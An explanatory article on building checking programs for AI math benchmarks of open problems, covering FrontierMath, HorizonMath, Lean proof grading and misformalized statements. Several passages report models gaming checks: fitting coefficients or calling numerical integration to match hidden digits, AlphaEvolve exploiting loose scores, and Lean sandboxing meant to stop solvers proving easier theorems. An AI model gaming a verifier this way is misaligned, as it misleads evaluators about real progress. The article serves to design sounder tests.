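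The designers therefore required the improvement to hold by n = 15. The recursive formula in the prompt gives k_15 = 43, so the solver's hypergraph for n = 15 must have at least 44 vertices. This makes the task checkable, but a construction that only beat the old bound from n = 1,000 would fail the test even though it answered the original question.

The conversion went less well for a question about knots. The unknotting number is the smallest number of times one strand must pass through another to undo a knot. Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One* asked for a program that decides whether this number is one. Unlike a book-graph program, which returns an object the verifier can inspect, this program returns only "true" or "false". The verifier could check an answer only by comparing it with the correct one, so the test used 300 hidden diagrams of knots whose unknotting numbers mathematicians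 already knew.

Existing methods had therefore settled every case in the test, and Epoch AI acknowledged that a collection of ad hoc tricks might pass. The test also allowed only one hour for all 300 knots, or 12 seconds each, so it would have rejected a correct algorithm that took a year per knot. Epoch AI's *Find an algorithm to determine if a knot has unknotting number one* explains that nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, and that an answer either way would be a major result. But the test had no way to accept a proof that the problem is undecidable. Epoch AI withdrew the task in July 2026 because the verifier could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

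Fast factoring is a better fit because the answers are easy to check even when nobody knows them in advance. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* requires a program that finds the two prime factors of a number N. The verifier chooses N at random from a size range the solver can specify, so a stored list of answers is useless. It then estimates how long the best known method would take on a single processor core and compares that with the program's running time.

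A program passes if it is at least 160,000 times faster than the estimate. This cutoff is the product of three allowances: 16 for the extra cores the program may use, 10 for errors in the estimate, and 1,000 for the improvement Epoch AI wants. The whole test lasts 30 minutes, so a program that spends all of it on one number must factor one that would take the best known method about nine years.

Multiplying the two factors proves that they are correct, but the solver's speed is only evidence that it has found a better method. No number of timed runs can establish how the method's running time grows as N gets larger, which would require a theorem. The high cutoff makes it very unlikely that good engineering alone would pass, but the verifier would also reject a method 100 times faster than any known one, which would be an important discovery. Epoch AI accepts this risk of false rejection.

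### Choosing the questions

A checkable question can still be trivial, hopeless or of no interest to mathematicians. Epoch AI therefore requires, in a call for contributors on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, that at least two professional mathematicians have tried to solve the problem, that a solution would be worth publishing in at least a standard specialist journal, and that a checkable solution probably exists.

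Epoch AI also sorts problems into four tiers of notability, meaning how much a solution would matter to mathematicians, as judged before anyone has found one:

| Tier | Standard for a solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two independent teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old and connected to broader questions | Book graphs |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical result were this good, but few people outside the subfield would notice | A family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points (since withdrawn) |
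| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline | The M23 polynomial |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it | Fast factoring |

The standards for the upper three tiers describe how other mathematicians would react rather than how hard the problem is. In the pilot, contributors rated the significance of their own problems. For the larger set, an editorial board of mathematicians Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviewed the submissions, which guards against contributors overrating their own specialities. When several tiers seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one to avoid downgrading a problem after somebody had solved it.

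Fixing the ratings in advance is meant to stop people from deciding, after an AI system has solved a problem, that it was never important. Epoch AI compared the pilot to a preregistration, in which scientists record their plans before they see the data. But after AI systems produced solutions to two of the problems, Epoch AI removed them as not notable enough. One was the hypergraph problem, whose contributor, Will Brian, had called the solution exciting. Epoch AI said its judgement did not depend on the solution's content. That may be true, but a rating offers less protection if it changes after the result is known. The board's review, which came after the pilot, should make such reversals rarer.

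Unlike news of individual successes, a fixed list also shows how many problems of similar interest AI systems have not solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes it as something of a "denominator" for those successes.

To judge difficulty, Epoch AI asked the pilot's contributors how many mathematicians had made serious attempts on their problem. The answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. It also asked how long the best-placed mathematician would need to work full time to have an even chance of solving it. Those answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and contributors warned that they might be no better than noise. The number of mathematicians who have tried is probably a better guide, since it at least refers to something that happened.

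Contributors also estimated the chance that the task could be solved as stated, and Epoch AI aimed for at least 80%. Many contributors were very unsure and gave figures between 50% and 80%. The estimate must account for the verifier's limits as well as the mathematics, because an object may exist but be too large to check. Epoch AI later dropped a problem for this reason.

Epoch AI excludes tasks that ask for a counterexample to a conjecture only when mathematicians broadly agree that the conjecture is true, as they do with Goldbach's. It included a task that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a statement about which four-dimensional shapes count as spheres, because mathematicians do not agree on whether that conjecture is true and the answer matters a great deal.

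It is harder to guarantee that brute force won't solve a problem. Epoch AI picked problems that computing power alone seemed unlikely to solve, but no one had tried an industrial-scale search on most of them. If an AI company ran a supercomputer on one for a month, it might succeed with less mathematical insight than the designers expected. The book-graph contributor thought that an expert could extend the known cases to about n = 30 with days or weeks of computing. Because the challenge asks for an algorithm that works for every n, extending the known cases would not be enough to solve it.

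Bloom adds that mathematicians have often misjudged how hard a problem is and discovered this only when somebody found a short, elegant proof. He would be a little disappointed if solutions came from clever brute force combined with obscure existing results, though he thinks specialists would still find such solutions useful.

### What a contributor delivers

A mathematician starts by proposing a problem, and discusses the details with Epoch AI. If both sides agree to go ahead, Epoch AI offers a paid contract for a package of four items:

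- an account of the problem's history and significance
- the verifier, with documentation and test cases
- the exact prompt for AI systems
- answers to a short survey about the problem

The account for the book-graph problem takes less than two pages. It states the question, lists the known cases, and explains who would benefit from a solution. It also says that a simple construction may exist, though several researchers have failed to find one, and that nobody knows whether the two-ring graphs are the right place to look. The separate prompt leaves all of this out. It sets the time limit, defines the graph, and fixes the order of the 0s and 1s so that a solver with the right mathematics does not fail because of the format.

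The verifier must run on a typical laptop in under an hour. Mathematicians who contribute problems can keep working on them after handing them over. Epoch AI pays the contributors with the help of a grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and income from selling access to the verifiers. These payments are the project's main cost, and the fee for each package depends mostly on how complicated its verifier is.

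## Writing and testing the checking program

*HorizonMath* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026), which includes the search for three orthogonal Latin squares of order 10, is a useful example of how designers build verifiers and how verifiers fail. It has more than 100 problems, and its checking code is public. Solvers submit a short Python function that returns a formula or a mathematical object. The verifier runs the function and checks the result in one of three ways. The last column shows the number of problems of each kind in March 2026, when the collection had 101.

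| Check | What the solver submits | When the verifier accepts it | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical match | A closed form | Its value agrees with a reference value | 59 |
| Improvement on a baseline | An object | It is valid and strictly beats the best published one | 33 |
| Property check | An object | It has every required property | 9 |

Every program that checks an object reads it in a fixed format, tests whether it meets the conditions, and returns either a failure message or a success with measurements, such as the object's size. In a record problem, another program compares one of these measurements with the best published value, which is stored in a separate file so that designers can update the record without changing the code that checks the mathematics.

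One record problem asks for seven rows of six whole numbers. Each row starts at 0 and increases, and the differences between numbers in the same row must all be distinct across the whole table. The aim is to minimize the largest number, and the record is 112. The verifier lists the 15 differences in each row, confirms that all 105 are distinct, and accepts the table if its largest number is at most 111. Because the differences are 105 distinct positive whole numbers, the largest number in the table must be at least 105, so the record can fall by at most seven.

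### A score that creates false records

A verifier can test every condition correctly and still wrongly accept a submission because it miscalculates the score. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 up to some limit. For example, the differences within {0, 1, 2, 6, 9} include everything from 1 to 9. Mathematicians want large limits from small sets, so they usually score a set by squaring its size and dividing by the limit, with lower scores being better. This set scores 25/9, or about 2.78, well above the record of 2.639.

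However, in their instructions for contributors, Wang and colleagues divide by one more than the limit. The score becomes 25/10, or 2.5, and the sample output shows these five numbers beating the record by 5.27%. An even smaller set, {0, 1, 4, 6}, covers 1 to 6 and would score 16/7, or about 2.29, though either set can be found with pencil and paper.

The extra 1 hardly matters for large sets, since dividing by 6,001 instead of 6,000 changes the score by less than 0.02%. The sample output is only an illustration, and the actual test may reject such small sets, but it shows why a designer should try the smallest possible inputs first. A score meant for large objects often behaves differently on tiny ones, which a solver searching for low scores will find.

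### Matching a formula to a number

Most HorizonMath problems ask for a closed form. One group involves moments of the Airy function Ai(x). The nth moment is the area under the curve Ai(x)ⁿ for positive x. The fourth moment has a known formula, ln 3 / (24π²), which is about 0.00463803. Nobody knows a formula for the fifth moment, which is about 0.001349358983.

The contributor of such a problem supplies the reference value, either through a script that computes it to at least 50 digits, usually by numerical integration, or from a reliable published source. The formula must match 20 of the reference value's verified digits, or all of them if there are fewer than 20.

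The prompt gives the model at most five significant figures, in this case 0.0013493. The model can use them to rule out bad ideas, much as mathematicians use numerical estimates. The remaining digits are used to test whether its formula is accurate beyond the figures it could have been fitted to. This test is needed because a wrong formula can easily match five figures by accident. For example, 8/77² equals 0.00134930005, which matches all five figures but is wrong at the next one, and the fraction has nothing to do with the Airy function.

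Suppose a program generates a million formulas whose values are spread evenly between 0.001 and 0.01. About 11 of them would match the five figures by chance, but the expected number matching 20 figures is about 10⁻¹⁴. If the reference had only eight verified digits, there would be about a 1% chance of an accidental match among the million formulas, and a search through a billion would produce about 11 such matches. A report of a match should therefore include D.

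This calculation assumes that nobody built the formulas to fit the target. A fraction with a ten-digit numerator and a ten-digit denominator can match almost any number to about 20 digits. A match is convincing when the formula contains far fewer arbitrary digits than it reproduces. The formula for the fourth moment contains only the numbers 3 and 24 besides π and the logarithm, so 20 matching digits would be overwhelming evidence for it even without a proof.

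### Right digits, wrong kind of answer

Hiding digits offers limited protection, because the prompt also defines the number. A model that can run code can compute the hidden digits itself. It could also skip the mathematics and submit a function that evaluates the Airy integral numerically. That function would match the reference to any number of digits, because it performs the same calculation.

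Wang and colleagues therefore restrict what a formula may contain. It can combine rational and algebraic numbers, constants such as π and e, elementary functions such as logarithms, and special functions available in mpmath, a Python library for high-precision arithmetic. It can't contain numerical integration, numerical equation-solving, or an unevaluated infinite series. Limiting the special functions to those in mpmath makes the rule definite, but a legitimate formula that needs a function missing from the library would fail.

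A text search of the code could catch some violations, such as a call to an integration routine. Others require judgement, so a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, checks each answer against a written set of rules. For example, hypergeometric functions are a large family defined by infinite series. Expressing a number as a hypergeometric value can be a discovery if the problem defines that number as an integral, but may only restate the problem in other notation if it defines the number as a series. The model also has to reject circular answers, which use a function whose standard definition already involves the target number.

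A harder case is a formula with coefficients chosen to fit the digits. For one HorizonMath problem, from the theory of random walks on a four-dimensional grid, a model submitted the sum of a quarter of a hypergeometric value (0.27965910) and π/104 (0.03020762). The sum is 0.30986672, while the correct value is 0.30986678. The judge rejected the answer because π/104 looked like an arbitrary correction. In a problem about distances in a six-dimensional cube, it rejected an answer with the coefficients 11/146 and 1/1813961 for the same reason.

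The random-walk formula is wrong at the eighth decimal place, so the 20-digit rule should have rejected it without the judge. Yet Wang and colleagues include it among answers that passed an initial numerical screen, so that screen must have been looser than the stated rule, at least for this problem.

Wang and colleagues give seven examples of answers that passed the screen but broke the rules. Two had fitted coefficients, and the other five used forbidden numerical methods, such as numerical integration, equation-solving by repeated approximation, or summing an infinite series. A verifier that relied on the screen alone would have wrongly accepted all seven. The 20-digit rule guards against accidental agreement, but none of these matches looks accidental. They illustrate the risk that a model calculates the number, or fits an expression to it, instead of finding a formula.

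The judge can also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues call the method extremely robust, and a human expert confirmed a new solution it had approved. They also acknowledge that it may accept answers with subtle loopholes or reject valid ones with unusual constructions. Checking the approved answers reveals only the first kind of error, so somebody must also read the rejected answers to find the second. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test that uses formal proofs instead, notes more generally that HorizonMath's reliability depends on hand-written code and filters.

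### What the models solved

In a run on 101 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved two open problems and five of the ten calibration problems, whose solutions are already known. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved three calibration problems and no open ones. Technical errors prevented GPT-5.4 Pro from completing 13 problems, so its score may be too low.

The calibration problems check that the test works and that models can express an answer in the required form. They do not measure discovery, so GPT-5.4 Pro's total of seven does not mean that it found seven new results.

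GPT-5.4 Pro's two successes were both on record problems. In one, the solver slides 128 thin triangles up and down, keeping their slopes fixed, to minimize the area they cover together. They would cover 0.5 without any overlap, and GPT-5.4 Pro reduced this to 0.10915. Because the triangles have straight edges, the verifier can calculate the covered area exactly instead of estimating it from sample points.

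The size of the improvement depends on which earlier record the designer compares it with. Wang and colleagues report a reduction of 8.44% from an older construction by the mathematician Uri Keich, and of 4.93% from a better one that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs, found in 2025. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures progress beyond what was already known.

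### A record that moved

The other success concerns the diagonal Ramsey number R(k, k), the smallest N such that every graph on N vertices contains either k vertices that are all joined to each other or k vertices with no edges between them. The problem asks for the smallest c for which the solver can prove that R(k, k) grows no faster than about cᵏ. The solver submits a polynomial and two step functions (functions constant on each of a series of intervals). A published theorem guarantees the bound if certain inequalities hold for every number between 0 and 1.

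The verifier has to cover infinitely many numbers, so it uses interval arithmetic, which calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits for an expression over a whole range at once. Testing a thousand separate points could miss a violation between two of them. Close to zero the limits become too wide to be useful, so below 0.001 the verifier uses functions that mathematicians have analysed by hand. GPT-5.4 Pro's answer passed, lowering c from about 3.7992 to 3.6961.

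Lu and Wang have since proved a bound with c = 3.69507 (*Retained-Set Descent for Diagonal Ramsey Numbers*, 2026). An answer of 3.6961 would still beat the original baseline, but it would no longer be a record. The designer has to keep checking the literature while the test is in use, or at least state the date of each baseline.

Lu and Wang's argument repeatedly reuses bounds inside one set of vertices while keeping another set fixed. It cannot be written as a polynomial and two step functions, so the verifier could not have accepted their better bound, even though it answers the question the problem poses. A record problem can cause false rejections whenever its stated goal is improvement by any method but it accepts improvements from only one.

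### Correct solutions that a verifier would reject

A false rejection can go unnoticed because it looks like any other failure, whereas a false acceptance produces an exciting result that somebody is likely to examine. In 2026 Epoch AI withdrew three tasks from FrontierMath: Open Problems because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions or because there might have been no solution to find.

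The first of these tasks was about del Pezzo surfaces, a family of surfaces defined by polynomial equations. A singular point is a place where a surface is not smooth, like the tip of a cone. In a number system where 3 counts as 0, all known del Pezzo surfaces whose singular points are of certain mild types have at most seven of them, but the problem's author believes that any number is possible. Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities* asked for a surface with at least eight. A solver that succeeded would then have to beat its own total, and after ten such rounds Epoch AI expected it to have found a general construction.

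The verifier could read surfaces in only three formats. In the first, the solver gives a smooth surface, defined by two quadratic equations in five coordinates, and a symmetry that changes the sign of some coordinates. Treating each point and its image under the symmetry as one point produces a new surface, which has a singular point for every isolated point that the symmetry leaves fixed.

This format could never have worked. Multiplying all five coordinates by the same number does not change the point, so if the symmetry flips the signs of two or three coordinates, its fixed points lie on a plane and a line. The prompt ruled out infinitely many common solutions, so the two quadratic equations have at most four on the plane and two on the line. If the symmetry flips the signs of one or four coordinates, the fixed points form a curve, which the prompt also excluded. The new surface therefore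 has at most six singular points of this kind, but the task required eight.

On 27 June, Epoch AI announced that the verifier couldn't handle the third format either. Only submissions in the second format could then succeed, and a correct surface that didn't fit that format would have failed. Epoch AI withdrew the task on 31 July because the verifier would not have detected correct solutions reliably enough.

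The second task asked for an algorithm that recognises knots with unknotting number one. Epoch AI required the algorithm to classify all 300 test knots correctly. A program with 99% accuracy on such knots would have had about a 5% chance of passing. This strict test is reasonable for a question that demands a perfect algorithm, but one wrong entry in the answer key would have made every correct program fail.

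The verifier could have checked the "true" answers more directly. As Epoch AI explains, a diagram of a knotted loop and one crossing change that undoes the knot are enough to prove that its unknotting number is one. A redesigned task could ask for this evidence. This would not help with "false" answers, because the right crossing may not appear in the simplest diagram of a knot. Trying every crossing in the given diagram without success therefore does not rule out an unknotting number of one.

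### When the counterexample may be too large

The third task concerned Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, which count certain arrangements of whole numbers. Each coefficient depends on three partitions, which are lists of positive whole numbers in decreasing order, with repeats allowed. Multiplying every number in all three partitions by t makes the Littlewood–Richardson coefficient a polynomial in t. For (3, 2, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 1), for example, the polynomial is t + 1. In 2006 three mathematicians conjectured that no such polynomial has a negative coefficient. The problem's author expects this to be false, and asked for three partitions whose polynomial has a negative coefficient.

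A proposed counterexample is three short lists, but the verifier has to calculate the whole polynomial. It can do this by counting the whole-number points inside a many-dimensional shape that grows with t. A polynomial of degree d is determined by its values at d + 1 choices of t, and the maximum degree rises quickly with the length of the lists. The author's formula allows a degree of up to 28 when the longest list has seven numbers, and up to 210 when it has 20.

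The task in Epoch AI's *A Negative Coefficient in a Stretched Littlewood–Richardson Polynomial* therefore allowed at most seven numbers per list, with a sum of at most 30. Yet Epoch AI's *Stretched Littlewood-Richardson coefficients*, the author's own account, suggests searching lists of up to 20 numbers and notes that calculations become hard beyond about six. The verifier covered barely more than people could already calculate, and it would have rejected a counterexample with eight numbers in a list even though that would have disproved the conjecture.

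Epoch AI removed the task in September because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample exists. The verifier may have handled every allowed input correctly, even if none of those inputs was a counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in its collection can't be solved as posed, partly because some of the required objects may be too large to check.

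### Testing a verifier before anyone uses it

The designer of a verifier for an open problem has no correct answer to test it on. Designers can partly make up for this by testing on warm-up variants, which are versions of the problem with known solutions. Epoch AI does this and also has people and AI models review the code. The fourth Airy moment is a natural warm-up for the fifth. A verifier for three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10 should accept the known triple of order 4 once the designer changes the size.

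A warm-up must test every answer format that the verifier accepts. For the surface problem, a designer could lower the target from eight singular points to seven and enter a known surface in each of the three formats. Failing to do this in the first format might have led someone to count the fixed points and discover the limit of six. The designer should also submit the same correct answer in several forms, for example with the rows of a table rearranged or a formula written differently, to check for false rejections.

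The next step is to test the verifier on wrong answers. The most useful ones satisfy every condition except one. For example, changing the 9 in {0, 1, 2, 6, 9} to 10 removes the differences 3 and 7, so a verifier that checks for every difference from 1 to 9 should reject the altered set. The designer can repeat this for each condition. If a wrong answer passes, the code either omits the condition it violates or tests it incorrectly.

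Some planted answers should try to exploit bugs in the program rather than test its mathematics. They should include empty lists, repeated entries, numbers of the wrong type, and the smallest sizes the format allows. Python also has a special value, "not a number", for which every greater-than or less-than comparison is false. A verifier that rejects an answer when its error exceeds a tolerance will therefore accept this value. It is safer to accept an answer only when its error is known to be a finite number below the tolerance. For closed forms, the planted answers should include a numerical integral, a long fraction that encodes the digits, and a formula that matches only the first 15 digits.

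Exact arithmetic with whole numbers and fractions removes another source of false acceptances. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, and rounding can make an inequality appear to hold when it doesn't. An automated search tends to find such cases, and AlphaEvolve has exploited loosely written scores. In the triangle problem, every position in GPT-5.4 Pro's answer is a multiple of 1/1024, so Wang and colleagues could confirm the area exactly. Where exact calculation is impossible, interval arithmetic can still give guaranteed bounds.

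The designer should also run the verifier on the largest input it allows, using the hardware it will run on, and compare that limit with the sizes at which experts expect to find a solution. The author's account of the Littlewood–Richardson problem shows a mismatch between seven and 20 numbers. If the two ranges barely overlap, the designer can build a faster verifier, ask the solver for extra evidence that makes checking easier, or choose another problem. If an answer exceeds the limit, the verifier should report that instead of "incorrect", which could hide a discovery.

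Keeping every submission lets designers correct a faulty verifier and run it again on the old answers without paying for new ones. They can also look for correct solutions that the faulty version rejected. HorizonMath, for example, saves the models' answers before it evaluates them.

Even a thoroughly tested checking program can accept a solution that doesn't solve the problem. Daniel Litt warns in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that some verifiers may measure "something weaker than what the problem is asking for" or have a weakness that a model can exploit. Epoch AI therefore adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it. The reviewer should check that the object answers the original question, which may be broader than the conditions in the code, and should recalculate the result with independently written software. Accepted solutions to open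 problems are still rare enough for an expert to examine every one.

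## Asking for a machine-checked proof instead of an object

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof of a general statement, which a purpose-built verifier cannot. It also uses the same checking program for every problem, whereas a purpose-built verifier needs new checking code for each question.

### A statement with the proof left blank

Goldbach's conjecture looks like this in Lean:

```
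theorem goldbach : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  sorry
```

In words, every even natural number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes p and q. The word `sorry` marks a missing proof, which the solver must supply. The definitions of `Even` and `Prime` come from Mathlib, a large public library of definitions and theorems for Lean.

Solvers usually write proofs as a series of short commands, which Lean expands into a complete chain of elementary steps. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check doesn't depend on how the solver found the proof or how long the search took. Any theorem can therefore have a generator-verifier gap if its proof is short enough to write out in full.

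Goldbach's conjecture, which Epoch AI left out of FrontierMath: Open Problems, can be a task in this format because either a proof or a counterexample counts as a solution. A task is impossible only if Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove the statement.

Questions about what happens as n grows can be posed in this format unchanged, even though no finite test can settle them. In 2003, for example, Benoit Cloitre conjectured an asymptotic formula for the number of non-empty subsets of {1, …, n} whose average is a whole number. One of Anthropic's Claude models proved the conjecture in Lean for $33, according to *OEIS Open*.

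Questions that ask for a value need more care. If a problem asks for the smallest n with some property, a solver could answer "the smallest n with that property" and prove this immediately. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public library of Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind, separates the answer from the proof so that a person can judge whether the answer is informative.

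Adamczewski and Bloom avoid the difficulty in FrontierMath Erdős by asking only for proofs or disproofs. One of their problems is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. Proving any one of them would settle all three, so one proof could add more than four percentage points to a model's score.

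### From submission to verdict

The grader starts with two files. It trusts the designer's statement but treats the solver's submission as a possible attempt to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, in the following procedure:

1. The solver works in an isolated environment without network access, where it can test its proof as often as it likes. Only the text of the proof leaves this environment.
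2. A clean copy of Lean compiles the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the submitted code can change.
3. Comparator confirms that the submitted theorem is identical to the trusted one, including every definition it depends on. Otherwise a solver could prove an easier theorem or change the meaning of a word such as "prime".
4. Comparator lists the axioms behind the proof and allows only Lean's three standard ones. This prevents a solver from simply assuming the result.
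5. The kernel checks the whole proof again from the beginning, without relying on any check the solver has already run.

The designer still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that Lean surely contains bugs, but expects false acceptances to be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) guard against false acceptances by running two independent checkers and counting a problem as solved only if both accept the proof.

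Formal checking can err in both directions, so a second checker can change a score. In OEIS Open, the best model on the full set solved 147 conjectures according to a checker called SafeVerify. A second checker, Comparator, rejected the solutions to five of these because the formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. These corrections reduced the total to 144 and changed the score by less than one percentage point.

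### Conjectures about integer sequences

The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a public catalogue of sequences such as the primes, and many of its entries include conjectures. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) started with 2,649 of these conjectures. They had Google's model Gemini select 500 that were interesting but not famous, and used an agent based on Gemini to translate them into Lean. They dropped eight for technical reasons, and their system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%.

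In August 2026 Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI published *OEIS Open*, which tests general-purpose models with a few simple tools on the same statements. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30%, GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%. Neither adding a library of 476,000 mathematics papers nor using a more elaborate agent made a difference on this subset.

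Solve rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. If that trend continued, raising the limit from $200 to $2,000 would raise the solve rate from 44% to about 54%. Adamczewski estimates that the best models would settle about 216 of the full set of 492 conjectures at $200 each. This estimate has a standard error of about 25 because it comes from only 100 conjectures.

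Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost $10 on average, but if each of the 345 unsuccessful attempts used its full $50, the whole run cost nearly $19,000, or about $130 per solved conjecture. That is still cheap for new mathematics if the results are worthwhile.

The importance of these conjectures is hard to judge. OEIS editors filter out contrived sequences, but one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. For 47% of the conjectures, the OEIS entry lists no links or references. Gemini's instructions also excluded famous problems. Adamczewski concludes that most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. The results show that models can settle many neglected questions cheaply and without help, but give little evidence of how models would do on problems that specialists have studied for decades.

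### Problems chosen for their importance

FrontierMath Erdős uses the same kind of check on harder problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. He had criticised using the whole list as a benchmark because the problems vary so much. Many of the problems that AI systems had solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques.

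Counts of solved problems can also mislead when one problem has several formal statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues reported solving nine of 353 Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these were nine statements from seven problems. Two of the seven remain open, because the system settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

For the new benchmark, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed to him the hardest and most interesting. He required that a solution to any of them, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He also tried to ensure that solving one problem would not immediately solve another, except for the three conjectures about colouring the plane. He acknowledges that the choice is personal, and seven of the problems, for instance, concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

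Five models each attempted every conjecture once, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. In the results Epoch AI published on 1 September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

For one of the two solutions, a purpose-built verifier would not have been enough. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs in which every n-vertex subgraph can be made bipartite by removing at most f(n) edges, where f(n) grows without limit, perhaps very slowly. They suspected that, however slowly f(n) grows, some such graph needs infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra proved that for some f, every such graph needs at most three colours. The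 counterexample is this function f, and the solution had to include a proof because no program could test the claim on every infinite graph.

During the same run, GPT-6 Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture of Erdős about sets of n whole numbers in which different subsets always have different sums. The powers of 2, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, and their largest member is half of 2ⁿ. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has it, and its largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had reached a fraction of about 0.22, and GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small. A set that beat 0.22 could have solved a record problem, but no finite collection of sets could have settled the conjecture.

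This disproof does not count towards the 3% because it cost $405, which is over the limit. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI estimated them, and the model received almost twice the intended budget. Including the disproof would have raised the score to 4%, so with this few successes, small changes in the rules can noticeably change the score.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. It solved the graph-colouring problem in all six attempts, but solved two of the others in only one attempt out of three, so a single attempt can fail on a problem the model can solve. Most of the remaining problems look much harder for this model, since another 172 attempts at 56 of them produced no solutions.

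Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of the OEIS subset at $200 per problem but none of the Erdős problems at $300 per problem. Both tests require complete proofs in Lean, so the difference must come mainly from the problems. The obvious explanation is that the Erdős problems are harder, although their proofs may also depend on more theorems missing from Mathlib.

By 29 October 2026, 17 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, a quarter of the set, had been solved. This running tally includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it is not a score for any model. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Problems that four of the five models could not solve in August were therefore not far beyond the reach of the field as a whole. For future models that may have been trained on the solutions, Epoch AI can exclude every problem solved before a model's training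 cutoff and compare models on the rest.

### Rediscovery and retrieval

Checking a proof with a proof assistant doesn't show whether the solver discovered it or copied it. Yao and colleagues used OpenFrontiers-Bench, a set of 200 problems with Lean statements, to measure how much this matters. Of the 200 problems, 110 had been solved during 2026 and 90 were still open. They tested seven models on 50 of the problems, including 40 solved ones, and gave each attempt three hours.

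No model solved more than seven of the 40 without web access, while the best solved 27 with it. Across all models, 167 of the 181 successes with web access came after the model retrieved a page containing a known solution. For one Erdős problem with a public Lean proof, the models failed in all 28 attempts without live web access but succeeded in 11 of 14 with it. Each success came after the model opened the problem's page or discussion thread, which links to the proof.

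The scores without web access depended on how the researchers ran the test. Several models gave up within minutes. When Yao and colleagues kept telling the models how much time remained and asked them to continue, GPT-6.1-sol's score rose from two to seven. A model's first decision to stop is therefore poor evidence that it can't solve the problem.

Even successes without web access may be contaminated. For half of the 110 solved problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the main mathematical idea. A newer model from the same company may have learned from that system's work even if its training data predate publication. Yao and colleagues therefore also report scores that exclude such problems. GPT-6.1-sol, for example, solved four of its 15 remaining problems.

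### When the formal statement is wrong

If someone left out the condition 2 < n from the Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, the statement would be false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A solver could disprove it in a line or two, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the original problem is called a misformalization. Lean's kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so it can't catch this kind of mistake.

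*Formal Conjectures* contains 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open problems, and its contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations. One involved polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 5. The Lean definition required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and sets those above the polynomial's degree to 0. The coefficient of x³ in x² + 3x + 5 is therefore 0, which is even, so the polynomial doesn't meet the definition.

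As a result, no polynomial met the definition. Any conjecture about all such polynomials would have been trivially true, and any conjecture that one exists would have been trivially false. The corrected definition considers only the powers up to the polynomial's degree.

About 87% of the corrected mistakes arose in translating an accurate source into Lean. Many came from Lean's conventions, such as counting 0 as a natural number or returning 0 when a subtraction would give a negative number. In other cases the source omitted a condition that specialists take for granted.

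Occasionally the source itself is wrong. Erdős problem 728 asked for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, with a + b larger than n by a stated margin. The original wording allowed the trivial solution a = b = n for large n, since both products are then n! × n!. Even a perfect translation of that wording would therefore have been useless as a test. The corrected version adds an upper limit on a + b.

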